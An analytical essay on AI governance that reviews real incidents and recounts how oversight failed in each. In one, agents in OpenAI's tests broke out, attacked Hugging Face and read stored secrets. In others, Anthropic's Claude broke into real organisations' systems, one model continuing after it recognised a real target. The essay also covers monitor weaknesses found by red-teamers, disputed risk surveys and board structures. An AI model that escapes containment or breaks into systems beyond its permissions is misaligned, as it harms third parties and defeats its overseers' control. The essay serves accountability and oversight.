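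At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the ones that had done most to coordinate the others. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but they don't know what it was. If a person was responsible, they interrupted the attack, perhaps without knowing it was happening. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

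Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about a separate test run in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's research infrastructure. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and that response, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as the passwords and keys that computer systems use to log in to one another.

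On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them while responding to its own break-in. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which recounts OpenAI's talk at a security conference, this was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible for the break-in. OpenAI (2026) made its agents' role public on 21 July.

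Even then, OpenAI needed several more days to stop everything. It reported on 23 July that all work with the experimental family of models had ended, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. On 29 July it shut down one more version it had missed. Clear authority to order a stop is less useful if the company has no complete list of where a model is running.

### What the leaders and the board knew

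OpenAI writes that its teams reported regularly to executive leadership after identifying the scope of the activity, so the first confirmed reports to leadership date from around 20 July. Its technical report describes no earlier notice to the chief executive, the head of research or the board. In September, Not For Private Gain wrote that the public did not know whether the board's Safety and Security Committee had been told about the earlier containment failures. The committee was to oversee the investigation, which began after the damage had occurred.

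The published evidence does not show whether a senior executive heard about the message board on 27 June, so it does not support a firm judgement of OpenAI's leaders. If an executive heard about it that day and agreed to continue, that executive judged badly. If no executive heard about it, the fault lies in how the company passes on bad news.

The outside investigation could not settle the matter, because the scope OpenAI had agreed with the investigators covered the agents' conduct but not OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues put the formal start at 26 June, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later, and they saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. The investigators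 spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, mainly to understand the agents' behaviour and the data.

As a result, no outsider has published a check of the 27 June advice or the reasons for the restart. OpenAI described its technical report as an account of technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so it may publish more.

### Other incidents, and how long they took to come out

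OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July. Staff soon found transcripts in which Claude, the company's model, might have reached the internet during hacking tests, and stopped all such tests the same day. By 24 July they had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

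Anthropic had run these tests in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither knew. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the earliest incident dated from April and that the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

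SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's first search missed a batch of transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting material for METR to review. They contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September. By then it had widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The outside investigation thus led to the discovery of a break-in before the investigators had published anything, because Anthropic had to collect its files for them.

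Meta had a similar case in August. Not For Private Gain groups it with Anthropic's as cases in which a company accidentally left models in an environment that did not confine them. In September, after a press report, Google confirmed an incident during a test in May. Another case, on 18 June, concerned the online portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older and disabled people. The government learned of it on 10 September.

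The table compares the delays. Where only the month of an event is public, the last column gives the shortest and longest possible delay.

| Case | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI staff see forbidden internet access, about 26 May | The attack begins, 11 July | 46 |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The attack begins, 11 July | Hugging Face discloses it, 16 July | 5 |
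| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The attack begins, 11 July | OpenAI finds evidence of its agents' role, 20 July | 9 |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The attack begins, 11 July | OpenAI discloses its role, 21 July | 10 |
| Medicare portal | The incident, 18 June | The government learns of it, 10 September | 84 |
| Anthropic, first three cases | The earliest break-in, April | Anthropic finds it, 24 July | 85 to 114 |
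| Anthropic, first three cases | Anthropic finds them, 24 July | Anthropic notifies the organisations, 27 July | 3 |
| Anthropic, first three cases | Anthropic finds them, 24 July | Anthropic discloses them, 30 July | 6 |
| Anthropic, fourth case | The break-in, January | Anthropic discloses it, 9 September | 221 to 251 |
| Google | The test, May | Google confirms the incident, September | 93 to 152 |

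OpenAI had the shortest delay between an event and its disclosure, but much of the credit belongs to Hugging Face, which detected the attack and disclosed it first. Anthropic disclosed its own cases before anyone else did, and within a week of finding them, but it had been unaware of them for months. A rule requiring prompt disclosure would have done little for Anthropic's victims, because they needed someone to read the transcripts in April.

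### Would different rules have changed the outcome?

In some of these failures, the decision-makers lacked facts that others had or that nobody had looked for. In others, they had enough information to act on but chose badly. A decision rule can help with both problems, but it has to address each one differently.

In May one team at OpenAI had access to the facts, which don't seem to have reached anyone else. If the company had required any successful connection to a forbidden address to stop the run and open an incident report, the run would have stopped 46 days before the attack, while the experimental model was still in training. Of all the changes considered here, this one would probably have made the most difference. The trigger has to be a successful connection, because thousands of agents with broken tasks will constantly attempt forbidden connections, and a company that stopped for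 each attempt would get little research done.

The advice of 27 June was mainly a failure of judgement. The rule for anomalies proposed in the previous section would have kept the run stopped until a fresh reviewer agreed to restart it. That would have changed the decision, but it might not have prevented the attack, which came from new runs on a rebuilt server. A reviewer who trusted the repair would have let those runs begin too. The rule would have been more valuable for producing a written record of the message board, which would have been available to the leaders on 5 July.

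On 23 July, Anthropic's staff stopped every hacking test because Claude might have reached the internet. OpenAI's on-call staff had stronger evidence but let the run continue. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Anthropic's staff had just read about Hugging Face and knew how badly such a test could end.

The restart of 7 July combined both kinds of failure. The leaders didn't know about the message board, but they did know that agents in this test had seized a server, and that the repair was about a day old. Requiring a small trial before the full launch would have offered only limited protection. If each agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, a trial with 100 agents would reveal the hole only about 10 per cent of the time, while in a launch with 20,000, at least one agent would almost certainly find it. A better rule would have kept the rebuilt server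 disconnected from every outside network until people who had not repaired it had tried to break it.

The response on 19 July was too slow. If the 30-minute limit that OpenAI later set for highest-priority alerts had applied to the 12:03 alert, the tests would have stopped at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

Requiring approval would not have prevented Anthropic's break-ins unless the rule also demanded evidence that the test was offline. Everyone involved believed that it was, so even a careful reviewer would have approved it. The evidence could have been a failed attempt to reach an outside address from the test machine, a check that takes a few minutes. Someone also has to be responsible for the check, since each of two companies can easily assume that the other has done it. If Meta's case was as Not For Private Gain describes, the same check would probably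 have caught the problem there.

The dates in the Medicare and Google cases bear more on notification than on containment. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would shorten the delay only if the company had known about the incident and kept quiet. If the company took most of the 84 days in the Medicare case to detect the incident, the remedy is better monitoring. A sensible rule would therefore require companies to record when they first had evidence of an incident, as well as when they reported it.

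### The companies' explanations and later changes

OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, a model trained to persist, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its goal. There is good evidence for the first. OpenAI's version of the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

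The word "rare" is harder to accept because agents had been trading messages and reaching the internet since May. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee saying "related incidents have been happening for a while". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reads the technical report as showing that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

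According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. These are reasonable descriptions of what went wrong with the models and the servers, but they don't cover two decisions that people made, the advice of 27 June and the approval of 7 July.

Anthropic's explanation changed within weeks. In July it called its three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mainly in the test set-up. But the same account reported that one of the three models had recognised that it was attacking a real system and continued, which was evidence against that explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, added two alignment problems to the operational one: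 motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public. The change also gives boards a reason to treat an explanation written six days after a discovery as provisional.

Both companies promised changes beyond the pauses in testing and training that followed. Anthropic said it would monitor test transcripts continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its outside partners more rigorously. In its September assessment, it announced a signed agreement for METR to investigate the incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred. METR's publication list, which runs to 5 November, includes no report from that investigation. The list also omits METR's August report on Hugging Face, so the missing investigation report is weak evidence that the work was unfinished.

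OpenAI's August plan comes closer to addressing who decides. The company said it would set triggers for escalating an incident according to its severity, specify which teams must take part in the response, and clarify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Nobody clearly held these powers on 27 June and 7 July. But the plan did not assign them to particular people or posts, so outsiders could not tell whether the person who approves a restart would be independent of the project.

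The plan also depends heavily on the monitors that had not been running in July, because staff with a clear right to stop a run can use it only if an alert reaches them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported that they had found a number of new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of attempts to defeat it.

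## Checking a lead's account of progress against the evidence

OpenAI used hindsight to estimate its new monitors' performance, so the result could hardly have been bad. When outsiders tried to defeat those monitors in October, it was a real test because nobody knew beforehand whether they would succeed. Much of what a lead tells a board is more like the estimate than the test. A lead can go on believing claims such as "the model can't do this yet", "the safeguard works" and "we're on schedule" almost whatever happens, even though they sound like findings.

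### Making a claim testable

A reviewer who wants to check a lead's claim of progress should first get the lead to write it down with a number and a date. Before anyone runs the test, the two agree on a result that would refute the claim. Somebody outside the project takes the measurement, and the reviewer receives the raw results as well as the lead's summary.

Suppose a model solves 9 of 60 hacking tasks, and the testers' software crashed during 20 of the 51 failures, so the model never got a fair attempt at those 20. A lead who didn't say in advance what score would count as weak can call 9 a weak result, and could have said the same about 15. Reviewers who don't see the raw results also won't learn about the crashes.

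At the imagined company in May, three of the lead's claims might look like this after a reviewer has worked on them.

| The lead's claim | Testable version | Result that refutes it | Who measures | What reviewers receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model can't break into a defended system yet" | With refusals off and three days to work, it takes over none of the 12 target machines | It takes over one | Testers who do not report to the lead | Every transcript, including runs the testers discarded |
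| "The monitor works" | It flags at least 95 of 100 staged escapes within ten minutes | It misses six or flags them late | Staff who did not build the monitor | A list of all 100 attempts, with the time of each alert |
| "We're on schedule" | All 14 planned safety tests finish by 1 June, at their planned length | One test is late, shortened or missing | An internal reviewer | The original plan and every later change to it |

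The lead's claim to be on schedule needs the most careful checking, because a lead can make it true by dropping work. The testers asked for three more weeks, but the lead can still ship in July by giving them only one.

One success would refute the first claim, but a failure shows only that these testers, with these tools, couldn't get the model to succeed in three days. The record should therefore include how hard the testers tried.

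Safeguards need testers who want them to fail. METR's *Updates* page lists an exercise from March 2026 in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The company then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Staff might have found the gap much sooner if they had sent the classifier forbidden test requests every week.

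### The survey of 16 staff

The most thorough public check of a developer's claim about its own progress concerns automated research. The fear is that an AI system could take over so much scientific work, including AI research, that dangerous abilities would arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very low.

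Anthropic's automated tests could no longer settle the matter because Claude Opus 4.6 already scored near the top of most of them. Researchers call such tests saturated, and they can't measure ability beyond their top scores. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

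Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, describes how the company arrived at that result. Five of the 16 participants first chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic sent those five direct messages and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four of them then answered "unlikely". The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. It told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

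The miscount changed one answer in 16, and METR had larger objections. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45 per cent would give the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model required a higher safety level. The key question was under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers pointed to higher risk. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed them hard, but METR had seen only summaries of those conversations.

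The argument also had a gap that no survey could fill. Anthropic had tried to show that Claude couldn't fully automate research, but METR pointed out that research could speed up enormously without full automation, and that the danger Anthropic described would still arise. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people only chose the direction.

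METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

Anthropic's claim turned out to be probably right, but Anthropic couldn't yet support it in February because much of the evidence that persuaded METR didn't exist then. A board should record separately whether a claim was right and whether the lead could support it at the time, because a lead who is right for poor reasons has given the board no grounds to trust the next claim. The board also won't have months of uneventful public use as evidence for a model that a company uses only internally.

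METR wrote a second version of its review to account for corrections that Anthropic was expected to make, including one to the miscount. METR advised readers to rely on the original version. That was sensible, because if a review is published only after the company has fixed its mistakes, readers cannot see how the company first described its evidence.

### How much 16 answers can show

Even if all 16 people had said no at once, the survey would have shown little about what Anthropic's staff as a whole believed. Suppose a share *p* of all the relevant staff would say yes. The chance that *n* people chosen at random all say no is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest share that is still reasonably compatible with *n* noes is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent, which gives an upper bound of

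1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 16 people the bound is about 17 per cent, so one in six of Anthropic's researchers could have thought the model was ready to replace a junior colleague, and a random sample of 16 could still have missed all of them. The bound is 18 per cent if only the 15 people who answered directly are counted, and about 26 per cent if the sixteenth person's real answer was yes. Before any follow-up, five of the 16 had answered yes, which is compatible with anything from 11 to 59 per cent of the researchers.

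The formula assumes a random sample of people who answer independently. If Anthropic chose the 16 in some other way, or if they had already discussed the question, the true share could lie outside these bounds. The bound also applies only to people's opinions about the model, and all 16 could agree and be wrong. METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". To bring the bound down to 1 per cent, Anthropic would have needed 299 people, all answering no, and under the original wording someone who put the chance at 49 per cent could still have answered no.

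The same arithmetic applies to tests of safeguards. A monitor that catches all of 50 staged escapes may still miss nearly 6 per cent of similar ones, and a model looking for a way past the monitor won't choose its attempts at random.

Spot checks can also miss rare errors in searches of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search for break-ins missed a set of transcripts because AI agents had done the searching. In the wider search, a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. If people reread 300 of these at random and found nothing that Claude had missed, the upper bound on Claude's error rate would still be 1 per cent, or about 92,000 transcripts. Finding rare events therefore requires a better search method as well as a spot check.

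METR's own experiment gave it another reason to doubt the survey. In 2025 Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20 per cent. In fact, they took 19 per cent longer with AI.

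The slowdown is out of date. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the original group now seemed to work about 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent faster. Neither estimate excluded a slowdown. METR thought both were probably too low, because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It still matters that skilled people, asked about work they had just finished, were wrong about whether a tool had helped them. A lead who judges a project's progress by how productive the team feels can easily make the same mistake.

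### The August report and the factor of two

Anthropic published its next risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July, on 14 August. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research as "low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* finds noticeably less conviction behind that rating. In February Anthropic had used both "low" and "very low" for automated research in different parts of its argument, so it is hard to tell whether its view had changed. Developers need to define their ratings so that readers can track them over time.

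METR reviewed the two parts of the report differently. For the misalignment section, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They called their review, published on 20 October, relatively lightweight. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi), sums up METR's position as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. METR took much the same position in May.

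For the more thorough review of the section on automated research, METR staff studied internal test scores, training data and staff surveys from mid-August to late October, and interviewed about 15 people. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

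Anthropic had updated that threshold since February. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. This was a far better claim to test than February's because it gave a number for speed, which METR had said the earlier argument neglected.

Anthropic's public report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false,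 but it left out the doubt that readers most needed to know about. Only reviewers with the private text could see the omission.

METR's own estimate, based on test scores, was that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. More test scores are unlikely to settle whether the company is above or below the threshold of two, so the threshold needs a rule for when the estimate's range includes it. Once Anthropic crosses the threshold, it has to make its models harder to steal and monitor its own AI development more fully. The safer rule is to treat the threshold as crossed once the range reaches it, because acting too late would leave the company without security it needed, whereas acting too early would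 mean spending money on security sooner than it had to.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a much larger effect. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal. Part of the difference may be overconfidence of the kind METR found in 2025. Part may be real, because somebody who becomes 12 times as fast at half of their work, and no faster at the rest, finishes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast.

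Another of Anthropic's figures is even harder to interpret. In September the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, and noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The figure depends on what counts as leading and on how the company divides its work into pieces. A better test would be for outsiders to rate a random sample of the same pieces of work without seeing the models' ratings.

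OpenAI measured itself on a metric similar to METR's main one and found only a small increase in the rate at which its models were improving, even though many of its employees used AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic may really have sped up more than OpenAI, but each company chose what to measure and publish, and no outside group has applied one method to both.

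Outsiders can't fully check METR's result either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. For example, METR's best guess was that the company's use of its own AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, but the public version omits most of the reasoning behind that number. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from Anthropic's directors or from a second evaluator, bound to secrecy, who could repeat the analysis.

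*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. A company's best test may therefore saturate between one risk report and the next, as Anthropic's did before February, so the company should have a replacement ready before that happens.

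Outside reviews are also slow. METR gave its verdict on the July models 113 days after 15 July, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. A lead who has to decide within hours whether to resume a run needs a reviewer who is already on site.

### Who the internal reviewer works for

NASA had such reviewers in January 2003, when a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and struck its left wing. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. Shuttles hit by foam on earlier flights had come home, so managers treated the strike as a repair job for later. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven astronauts.

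Checking the raw data would have discredited the analysis that the managers relied on. Engineers had estimated the damage with a software model, and the foam was about 640 times larger than the pieces used in the tests behind that model. The model predicted deep damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, but the analysts thought it usually overestimated the damage, and the managers came to believe the crew was safe. Investigators ran a proper test only in July, when they fired foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

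The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA's safety staff were in no position to challenge this because they depended for resources on the shuttle programme they were supposed to check. They attended the meetings about the flight but contributed little. The board recommended a separate technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs. It also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff.

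An AI company can copy most of this. Its internal reviewers should report to the board's safety committee, which should also set their pay and budget. The budget has to include computing power, because reviewers who must ask the lead for it can run only the tests the lead allows. Reviewers should also be able to open logs, transcripts and test results without asking the project. Independent reporting and protection from dismissal aren't enough if the lead can still decide a reviewer's next job, because a reviewer who hopes to join the project has a reason to be agreeable.

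Publishing reviewers' names and findings gives them some further protection. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic published an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger alongside METR's external one, so anyone could see which colleagues had judged the work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a different internal check, a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of misalignment risk. Claude may well catch errors in the argument, but Anthropic trains Claude, and the assessment is about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted.

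In August 2026 a public dispute began over OpenAI's internal review. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and stressed that this happened a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. She wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for biological risk, hacking and other areas, that nobody appeared to have lost a job, and that no single team any longer had an overview of all these areas.

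An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

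Both sides describe specialists who each look after one kind of risk, so they agree on more than the argument over "disbanded" suggests. OpenAI has a reasonable case for this arrangement, since a biology specialist who works alongside the biology researchers may notice more than a general reviewer would. But it can miss risks that combine, for example in a model that is good at both hacking and AI research and that no single specialist would stop. Whether the team still exists matters less than who combines the specialists' findings into one judgement, whether that person has a separate budget, and who can dismiss them. OpenAI partly answers this by naming Jain in its statement, but doesn't say who she reports to. A board could find out the rest in an afternoon by asking for the reporting lines before and after July and for the latest assessment that covers all the risks together.

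Internal reviewers can also become lax, so the board needs a way to notice. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposes internal audit, which banks and other large companies already use. Internal auditors are employees who are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. They examine whether the company's risk management works, including the work of the internal reviewers, but they don't run the project or set its safeguards. Schuett expects this to give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and suggests that auditors could also be a point of contact for whistleblowers.

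At the imagined company, an auditor might take ten of the 40 claims the lead made to the board last quarter and trace each to the logs. If four of the 40 were false, the auditor would have a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Because the lead wouldn't know which ten the auditor would choose, the lead would have good reason to be careful with all 40.

Schuett acknowledges that audits slow work down, that senior management can win the auditors over, and that an auditor who doesn't understand the technology will miss what matters. The last problem is especially hard for an AI company, because the people best able to read a training log usually work on the training run. The company could second researchers to the audit team for a year and keep them away from their old projects, but they would still be checking the work of people they expect to rejoin.

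## What a board needs in order to overrule a project lead

An auditor who finds that a lead's claim is false has to report this to someone who can act on it. In most companies that is the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can overrule them. But a board needs more than the legal right to overrule. OpenAI's directors used their right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, and he was back within days. To stop the imagined run in March, directors would also have had to hear about the alert, find time to read the logs, understand them, and be willing to anger the person who runs the company.

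### Five tests for an outsider

A board needs legal power, information that doesn't pass through the lead, technical competence, time and staff, and independence from both the lead and the investors. Almost any company can claim to have all five, so a useful test requires evidence that is hard to fake, such as a clause or a date.

| What the board needs | Test | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Ask for the clause that lets the board stop a training run in progress, and who can change it | "The board can delay a launch" |
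| Information | Pick the latest serious incident and ask who told the board, and on what date | "The chief executive, at the next scheduled briefing" |
| Competence | Ask for one safety test that a director requested and management had not proposed | "Directors attend briefings on AI" |
| Time and staff | Count the people who work only for the safety committee | "Project staff help when the committee asks" |
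| Independence | Count the directors who could vote against the lead without risking money, business or their seat | "The board considers most of its members independent" |

A company could answer most of these questions without giving away a trade secret, so a refusal to answer is some evidence of weakness.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's rules are unusually public because it had to negotiate its present structure. In October 2025 it made its business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after securing 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but a substantial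 improvement on the company's first proposal.

The OpenAI Foundation has strong legal powers on paper. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it alone appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. On safety and security matters, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model's measured risk is low enough for the company's own rules to allow it. These powers don't depend on the size of the Foundation's stake, which Fortune (2026) puts at 26 per cent, slightly below Microsoft's 27 per cent.

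It is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run. The memorandum promises it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in developing models as well as deploying them. That could cover a restart like the one on 7 July. But outsiders can see only a summary of the clause that creates this right. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security matter.

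The committee has used its power over releases. In November 2025 its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever delayed one. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

This is good evidence that the committee's power is real, but Kolter's two delays are hard to interpret without knowing when they happened, why, or how many releases the committee reviewed. It delayed a quarter of releases if it reviewed eight, but one in 20 if it reviewed 40. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the delays were short and caused little disruption. Both requests concerned releases, so they don't show whether the committee would step in during training.

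The committee's information comes largely from the people it oversees. When OpenAI set up the committee in its current form in 2024, it said company leadership would brief members on safety evaluations, though members would also have regular contact with the safety and security teams. Under the memorandum, Kolter may attend every meeting of the business's board and receives any safety information its directors get. This access doesn't help with facts that management withholds from the directors or hasn't noticed.

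The Hugging Face attack is the obvious test case, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the committee knew about the warnings in May and June. According to InfoCom, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by 11 September, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked about his view of its safety work since. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, introduced outside evaluators who could become a second source of information for the committee if they can report findings directly to it.

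OpenAI does well on competence. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon. Paul Christiano, who joined him as a director on 9 September 2026, led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. On the day he joined, Christiano publicly put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 15 per cent within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He is therefore unlikely to hold back his concerns in meetings.

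Time is scarcer. Kolter runs a university department, and Christiano is also a senior adviser at a US government centre that evaluates AI models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. If five committee members each gave two days a month, they would provide 120 days of oversight a year, about half of one full-time job. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business.

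If the committee does lack staff, the company's budget is probably not the cause. The memorandum obliges the business to supply, free of charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, with the Foundation's board settling any disagreement. The directors could therefore insist on a staff of ten, but they may not think that is their job. When Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the business as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

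The two boards also share most of their members. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the restructuring, counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the business's board. Those nine must put the mission first whenever they deal with safety. But a director who has approved a sales forecast for the business will find it harder to delay the product it depends on.

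Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. In July 2026 the company appointed David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both men run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. The campaign page adds that Adam D'Angelo, one of the safety committee's original members, personally holds shares in Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. These ties don't prove that anyone has voted badly, but they make it unwise for the memorandum to let the board decide which of its own members count as independent.

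The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano now fills that role. He may observe meetings of the business's board but has no vote on it. According to the campaign page, his appointment met the requirement, but the memorandum's wording leaves some doubt because it refers to a "current" director. If that meant someone already on the board in October 2025, one of the directors with two seats should have given one up. The practical difference is small, since eight directors would then have sat on both boards instead of nine.

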